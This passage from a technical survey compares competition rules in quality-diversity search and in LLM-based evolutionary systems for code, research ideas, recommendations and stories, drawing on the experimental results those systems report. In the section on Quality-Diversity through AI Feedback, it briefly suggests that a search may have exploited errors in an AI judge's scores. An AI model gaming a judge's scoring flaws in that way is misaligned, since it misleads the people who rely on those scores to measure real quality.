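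Neither of these studies used a grid. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) measured the problem directly in MAP-Elites on four simulated robot tasks. They evaluated each elite another 512 times and built a corrected archive from the median results. On all four tasks, methods designed for noise had higher corrected QD-scores than MAP-Elites. On a two-legged walker, even a version that created random candidates instead of improving existing ones did better than MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully think this is because MAP-Elites keeps producing similar candidates until one gets a lucky evaluation.

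### Noise in the descriptor

Noise can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) used MAP-Elites to find controllers for a swarm of simulated drones. They could calculate the score exactly from a controller's settings, but the three descriptor values came from simulations that gave different results each time, so the problem came entirely from the descriptor.

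They searched with one, five or ten simulations per candidate, then simulated every stored controller another 100 times and filed it again:

| Simulations per candidate | Controllers in the archive | Left after filing again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 |

When each controller had been simulated only once, about three quarters of the archive's apparent variety disappeared at the second filing. Many controllers had reached their cells by luck and belonged in cells that others already occupied. Using ten simulations per controller instead of one made the original archive more accurate, but left only 6% more controllers after the second filing.

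Engebraaten and colleagues also noticed that controllers in hard-to-reach cells were often far from their own average behaviour. They suggest that MAP-Elites may favour erratic candidates, because these occasionally land in a cell that nothing else can reach. Something similar could happen when a language model assigns descriptors. If it labels a vague proposal differently each time, that proposal has more chances than a clear one to land in an empty cell.

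### Checking the winners again

The obvious solution is to evaluate every newcomer several times before it enters the archive. But with 32 evaluations per candidate, the search can test only 1/32 as many candidates in the same total number of evaluations. Repeated evaluation can also reduce the variety that the search discovers, as Flageat and Cully found on two of their tasks. They think this happens because the method rejects unreliable early candidates, such as robots that walk only sometimes, whose offspring might have become reliable.

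It usually works better to let candidates in and check them later. *Extract-QD Framework* proposes a method that uses a quarter of its evaluations to recheck candidates already in the archive, so with 128 evaluations per round, it tests 96 new candidates and rechecks 32 old ones. It removes each rechecked candidate from its cell, averages all its results so far, and files it again. Each cell stores up to eight candidates, so another can take over if the top one turns out to have been lucky or misfiled. The method beat all existing ones on the hardest task, a four-legged robot, and matched the best of them on the other tasks.

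Other methods take different approaches:

- Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, describe one that deletes a candidate if repeated evaluations put it outside its cell too often.
- Deep-Grid, which Flageat and Cully tested, lets any newcomer replace a stored candidate, even one with a higher score. Lucky candidates cannot stay forever, but the method has trouble settling on the best ones.
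- Per-cell acceptance thresholds that move only part of the way towards each new score also make lucky elites easier to replace.

Better measurement doesn't always lead to a better search. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, but over a whole run none of them beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring on 64 unused questions did correct the loop's reported progress on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The equivalent for a finished archive would be a second round of scores that played no part in the search.

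### A thousand cells share one budget

Local competition spreads the search's effort thinly across many elites. If 1,000 cells are full and the search picks parents uniformly, each elite gets about a thousandth of the attempts. With a budget of 100,000 evaluations, that is about 100 offspring each, or 75 if a quarter of the budget is used for rechecks. After the first 1,000 attempts, about 37% of the elites will have no offspring, just by chance. The effort isn't necessarily wasted, though, since one elite's offspring can improve another cell.

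How much competition occurs within each niche depends on how many candidates can be evaluated. A simulator can test millions of robots, but a panel of experts might manage only 500 flooding proposals. A grid with 1,000 cells would be mostly empty, and few proposals would compete. If the user wants at least 50 attempts per cell, 500 evaluations are enough for only ten cells. Larger cells let more proposals compete, but the competing proposals are less alike, and the judge may penalise them to different degrees.

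Results at one budget may not hold at another. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary search strategies that use language models on five tasks, with different numbers of starting points and rounds. The order of the strategies changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that was worst with one starting point was best with 40. Global ranking may therefore do better than local ranking in a short trial but worse in a longer search, or the reverse.

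In the maze experiment, choosing MAP-Elites parents by novelty rather than uniformly made no significant difference to progress in either harder maze. A designer trying to save effort by choosing more promising parents would benefit more from knowing in advance which ones will have offspring that last.

### Entering the archive and staying in it

Calamita and colleagues tried to predict this in Dominated Novelty Search, where a newcomer anywhere can push out a stored candidate. They used a simulated robot arm and two walking robots, with archives of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 places. Each search produced 256 offspring per generation for 10,000 generations. They recorded up to twelve facts about each pairing, such as the parent's score, age and number of ancestors, and checked whether each offspring entered the archive and whether it was still there 1,000 generations later.

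A candidate that enters such an archive may soon be replaced. On the four-legged robot, about 10% of offspring, or 26 per generation, entered the archive. Once an archive is full, each new entry replaces another candidate, so at that rate candidates would stay in an archive with 1,024 places for an average of about 40 generations.

Several of these facts had opposite relationships with entry and survival. Ancestry was the clearest case, and its link with survival was stronger in larger archives. On the four-legged robot, a parent whose offspring survived had a longer ancestry than one whose offspring didn't about 60% of the time with 256 places and 70% with 4,096.

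Calamita and colleagues also tried using these patterns to choose parents, again on the four-legged robot. Favouring either long or short ancestries gave almost the same QD-score as choosing parents uniformly. Favouring high scores made no difference when the top parent was about seven times as likely to be chosen as the bottom one. When the top parent was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, the QD-score in the largest archive fell by 64% and coverage dropped from nearly 100% to 52%, while the best score hardly changed.

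The study covers only Dominated Novelty Search. In a MAP-Elites grid, only a rival in the same cell can displace the letters proposal E, so the main risks are that a rival scores higher by luck or is assigned to the wrong cell. Under either rule, saving a copy of E elsewhere would preserve it for the user, but the search could no longer build on it.

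## Which rules do current AI search and research systems use?

Most current systems compare candidates locally at one stage and globally at another. In these systems, language models write new candidates, and in some cases they also score them and assign each one to a niche.

### A language model as judge of quality and kind

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced a MAP-Elites system in which language models write, score and classify short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. In each round, the system picks a stored text at random and prompts a language model with it to write a new one. A second model answers a yes-or-no question about the new text's quality, and the probabilities of the two answers determine the text's score. The same model also places the text on a scale, for example from romance to horror. The usual MAP-Elites rule then determines whether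 the text enters the grid.

The experiment included a global rival, which kept the 100 highest-scoring texts whatever their kind. Each method had five runs of 2,000 rounds. The grid had significantly higher QD-scores, but that measure favours local competition, so the human ratings are more informative:

| Method | Average human quality rating | QD-score from human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with one text per cell | 3.90 | 0.772 |
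| Pool of the 100 highest scores | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Fixed prompt, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |

Human readers thought the global pool's texts were worse on average than the grid's, although the pool selected only for quality. One possible reason is that the search exploited errors in the AI judge's scores. Scores above 0.995 agreed less well with human opinion, and a pool of top scorers would collect texts in that range. However, the fixed prompt did about as well as the grid. The readers were co-authors and colleagues who did not know which method had produced each text, and they saw only a selection from one run of each method.

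In a further test, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them out of ten and assigned each to one of five genres and one of five tones. The grid reached a QD-score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 separately written poems. Some limerick cells stayed empty because GPT-4 never wrote a poem that fitted them, and local competition cannot protect a kind of candidate that the search never produces. A later version therefore told GPT-4 which genre and tone to write.

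### Where current systems compare candidates

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to improve programs, is the best-known recent system of this type. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers mention MAP-Elites and islands (separate populations that sometimes exchange members) as inspirations but give no details. The table below therefore lists OpenEvolve, an open-source system that implements both.

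The other systems search for different things. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. LIMEN, the system in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), evolves what a learning agent observes and what earns it a reward. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolves mathematics problems for training a language model, and *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) evolves programs that fight one another in a simulated computer.

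Three systems produce research ideas: Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025); SciDER; and alien sampling, a method from Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) in *The Alien Space of Science*.

| System | Admission | Parent selection | Final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | Local: best in its cell | Uniform | Whole grid |
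| OpenEvolve | Local: best in its cell on its island | Partly global: some parents come from a list of top scorers | Global: highest score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No contest: any agent that can still edit code | Global: by score, reduced for agents with many offspring | Global: highest score |
| LIMEN | Local, after a global minimum on some tasks | 70% by score from the whole archive, 30% uniform from one island | Global: highest score |
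| DéjàQ | Local: best in its cell | Global: high scorers, rewritten to suit weak cells | None: training draws on the archive throughout |
| DEI | Local: best in its cell, with one grid per model | Uniform within a grid | Global: highest score |
| *QD-Rec* | Local: novel, or better than its nearest neighbour | Uniform for examples; predicted score plus a novelty bonus for items | Whole archive |
| AI co-scientist | All ideas enter one tournament | Global: the ranking directs computing effort | Global ranking, with a map of similar ideas |
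| *SciDER* | Global: top four by combined rank | Survivors; higher ranks favoured when combining ideas | Global: highest combined rank |
| Alien sampling | Global: top 300 of all combinations | None | The same 300 |

### Grids inside islands

An island model divides the population into several groups. A new candidate joins its parent's island and competes there, and the system periodically moves or copies the best candidates on each island to others. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve use islands to counter premature convergence. Even if one island fills up with computer simulations, another may still be developing laboratory models.

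But an island groups candidates by ancestry, not necessarily by kind. Without a grid, a flooding proposal based on letters would compete with any simulations on its island, and a judge's penalty on letters would count fully against it. The penalty would also make the proposal less likely to migrate, since migrants are usually the top scorers. Islands can therefore delay global competition without cancelling a penalty on a whole niche.

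*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for finding documents, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid. A program can displace one on another island only by migrating there, and even then it competes only for its own cell. The grid's two dimensions are the length of the code and how much its text differs from that of other programs. Neither measures what method a program uses, so two programs with the same method can occupy different cells because one is longer, while programs with quite different methods may have to compete.

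A system with a component called MAP-Elites may also rely heavily on global ranking. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), this component stores the ten best algorithms and supplies five of them as examples, always including the current best. The parents, which are the algorithms to be developed next, come from five islands. According to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), OpenEvolve's grid also supplies examples but does not affect which program is chosen as the parent. An unusual program that wins its cell may therefore influence later programs without ever becoming a parent.

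*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested the grid and migration between islands separately. Its system beat AlphaEvolve's results only when it used the grid. Migration also helped, but too much of it reduced diversity.

Donaghy and Rastogi provide figures for a related question, whether several grids are better than one. Their programs play Core War, a game in which each program tries to crash the others. In the divided versions, four grids each sent their best program to the others after every round, and a recipient stored it if the matching cell was empty. All versions made about the same total number of language-model calls. At the end, Donaghy and Rastogi merged the four grids and kept the best program in each cell:

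| Version | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One grid, one model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four grids, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four grids, four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Using different models filled more cells, but dividing the search did not. The QD-scores are less reliable because the versions did not all face the same opponents, and the caption to one graph contradicts the table by putting the same-model version ahead.

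### An archive that admits anything that works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. In each round, an agent from the archive examines its own results on a set of programming tasks and rewrites part of itself. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than every other agent. This is a feasibility test, since an agent that failed it could not continue the search.

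When the system chooses parents, an agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero. In a simplified version, each candidate's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. In the flooding archive, simulation A has a score of 8.5 and four offspring, laboratory model D has 7.2 and one, and the letters proposal E has 5.4 and none. Their weights are 1.7, 3.6 and 5.4, so E has about a 50% chance of being the next parent. Without its two-point penalty, the chance would be 58%. The competition is global, but a low score hurts E much less than it would under a rule that always picks the top scorer.

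After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Two steps leading to the best agent lowered the score. A search that accepted only improvements on the parent would have abandoned that line of agents.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which always rewrote the newest agent that could still edit code. The full system did better on both sets of tasks, but the version without an archive had to continue from a bad rewrite even if the previous agent had been better. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the system so that it can also rewrite its own method of improvement, describes a similar comparison in which each new agent automatically becomes the next parent. A version that kept only the few highest scorers would better test whether a broad archive is necessary.

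### Parents chosen by score

LIMEN sorts its candidates by how many quantities the learning agent observes and how complex its reward program is, and scores each one by how often the agent succeeds after training. If LIMEN held flooding proposals A, D and E on one island, its mixed rule for choosing parents would give E about 28% of the attempts, compared with 33% under uniform choice. A candidate that never succeeds gets far fewer attempts, because a score of zero excludes it from the 70% of choices that depend on score.

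The grid probably had little effect on LIMEN's results. Each run tried 30 candidates and typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so at most half the candidates can have landed in an occupied cell. The main comparisons also keep the archive and change what evolves, so they are not evidence for any competition rule. They do support evolving observations and rewards together, which led to 85% success in the hardest of three game tasks, compared with 1% for evolving rewards alone.

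DéjàQ targets low-scoring cells. Each cell holds mathematics problems with a particular setting, such as environmental or scientific. A problem's score is its "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model in training solves it. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for problems the model always or never solves. The system picks a high-scoring problem and uses a language model to rewrite it for a setting whose current problems score poorly.

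If this rule were applied to flooding proposals, a penalty on letters would lead to extra attempts at letters, because the letters cell would look weak. But those attempts would often start from a high-scoring simulation, so E itself might rarely become a parent.

### An AI check for novelty

In QD-Rec, a new recommendation competes on quality only if a language model judges that it isn't novel. The more readily the model classifies recommendations as novel, the less competition there is.

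The number of recommendations that enter the archive without competing on quality varies widely by task. Each run began with ten entries and evaluated 1,000 more. When the system recommended machine-learning papers to a researcher interested in open-ended search, the archive ended with an average of 730 entries. Only novel recommendations enlarge the archive, so about 720 of the 1,000 entered without competing on quality. When the system recommended customers for an online training course, only about 72 did.

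*QD-Rec* also tests a change in selection. The full system chooses which item to write about next by its predicted score plus a bonus for being unlike items already in the archive. A simpler version chooses at random. The table gives averages over five runs, with scores out of ten:

| Task and writing model | Random: score | Random: archive size | Full system: score | Full system: archive size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
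| Companies for Disney to buy, stronger model | 2.51 | 135 | 2.91 | 214 |
| Papers for the researcher, stronger model | 5.26 | 690 | 5.32 | 730 |
| Papers for the researcher, weaker model | 5.03 | 247 | 4.87 | 353 |

Scoring each item against all the others can therefore guide the search without shrinking the archive, at least when combined with a novelty bonus. Both versions use the same admission rule, so comparing them does not test that rule.

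### One ranking for all research ideas

Google's AI co-scientist ranks all its hypotheses in one tournament. A language model compares two at a time, and each result changes their Elo ratings, which work as they do in chess. The tournament pairs similar hypotheses more often than dissimilar ones and gives priority to new or highly ranked ones.

When two letters proposals meet, a penalty on letters cancels, as it does within a MAP-Elites cell. It counts when a letters proposal meets a simulation. In the standard chess version of Elo, the chance that A beats B is:

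1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Suppose the letters proposals deserve to win half their matches against simulations, but the penalty reduces this to 10%. Their ratings would settle about 380 points lower. The best letters proposal would still rank above the other letters proposals, but all of them would sink in the overall list.

If similar hypotheses were compared only with one another, no Elo points could pass between groups, and each group's average would stay at the starting rating. Competition becomes more global as different kinds of hypotheses are compared more often. This follows from how Elo ratings are calculated, but an actual tournament may end before the ratings settle. The co-scientist also maps how similar the hypotheses are, which helps it show users a varied selection.

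SciDER ranks the proposals in its pool on each of its four criteria, which avoids the effect of a language model's scores drifting, as they can, from one run to the next. If the model scores every proposal one point lower in the second run, fewer proposals reach a fixed minimum, but the ranking stays the same.

A penalty on one niche can still change the order, because proposals of different kinds share one list. The competition therefore remains global.

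Ranks also depend on what else is in the pool. SciDER converts rank r among n proposals into a score of (n + 1 − r)/n, so a letters proposal that ranks third of four scores 0.5. If the search adds four variations on a simulation that all rank higher, the letters proposal drops to seventh of eight and scores 0.25, although its quality hasn't changed. Unusual proposals get some help from novelty, which makes up 30% of the combined score, with 25% each for feasibility and impact and 20% for specificity. A proposal that ranks first of eight for novelty, last for feasibility and fifth on the other two gets 0.556, just below the pool's average of 0.5625.

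*SciDER* compares the best ideas before and after the evolutionary search. On an outside benchmark, novelty rose from 45.79 to 56.67 and quality from 3.64 to 4.06 out of 5. The quality score measures similarity to particular published papers, so it may undervalue unusual ideas. The comparison shows a benefit from the search as a whole but does not include another selection rule.

### Looking for ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

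Alien sampling uses a global ranking to look for unusual ideas. It works as follows:

1. A language model breaks 16,068 papers on language models into short statements about methods. The system groups these into 273 recurring "idea atoms".
2. A coherence model learns which atoms occur together in papers and estimates how plausible a new combination is.
3. An availability model learns which atoms tend to appear in the same researcher's work. It estimates how close a combination is to the work of any group among 39,791 authors.
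4. The system ranks all 3,353,896 combinations of three atoms and keeps the top 300. A language model turns each into a short proposal.

The ranking uses this score:

F = (1 − β) · z_C + β · z_U

Here z_C is coherence and z_U is unavailability, each relative to the average combination, and β sets the balance between them. Artiles and colleagues used β = 0.7, which gives most of the weight to unavailability. The method has no niches and never checks whether the 300 ideas differ from one another, but they turned out to be varied. In the table, the effective number of ideas counts near-copies as less than one idea each. The human ratings cover only ten ideas per method:

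| Source of 300 ideas | Effective number of ideas | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Alien sampling | 225.2 | 4.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 300 separate requests | 56.5 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 300 separate requests | 97.4 | 3.68 |
| Random combinations | 250.4 | 3.75 |

When Claude produced all 300 combinations in one request, its effective number rose to 197.9, which means much of its repetition came from not seeing its earlier ideas. Alien sampling also won slightly more of its matches before an AI judge (55.6%, against 54.4% for Gemini and 48.9% for Claude). But the judge had instructions to prefer plausible ideas that researchers were unlikely to have, which is what Alien sampling searches for.

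Artiles and colleagues also built the models from papers published before 2025 and checked whether the top 10,000 combinations appeared in papers from 2025. With β = 0.4, the list included 40 combinations whose atoms had never appeared together before, compared with about 12 expected by chance. With β = 0.6 it included 16, and with β = 0.9 none. This test therefore gives less support to a β as high as 0.7, although unavailable ideas may take more than a year to appear.

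An automated system then refined ten ideas from each source, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ideas centred on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, at first, and eight did by the end. Gemini's count rose from four to five, while alien sampling's stayed at zero. Artiles and colleagues think repeated refinement pulled ideas towards a familiar topic.

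The size of this effect is uncertain with so few ideas, but it matters for how a search stores its results. If refinement turns a letters proposal into a simulation and the system overwrites the original, the letters niche becomes empty. A MAP-Elites archive that reclassified the refined version would put it in the simulation cell and keep the original in the letters cell.

### Archives of research proposals

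Nobody appears to have used the same judge and budget to compare an archive that keeps the best research proposal of each kind with one that keeps the highest-scoring proposals overall. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports a similar comparison, but for opinions and stories.

QD-Rec is the closest in subject because its archive stores machine-learning papers, each with a written reason why it suits a particular researcher. The reasons recommend existing papers rather than propose new studies. QD-Rec also compared its archives of children's books with two methods that reorder a list to balance relevance and variety. The archives contained books that readers had rated more highly. However, the archive methods could learn from up to 1,000 of those ratings during the search, while the reordering methods used none, so the difference may come from the feedback rather than from local competition.
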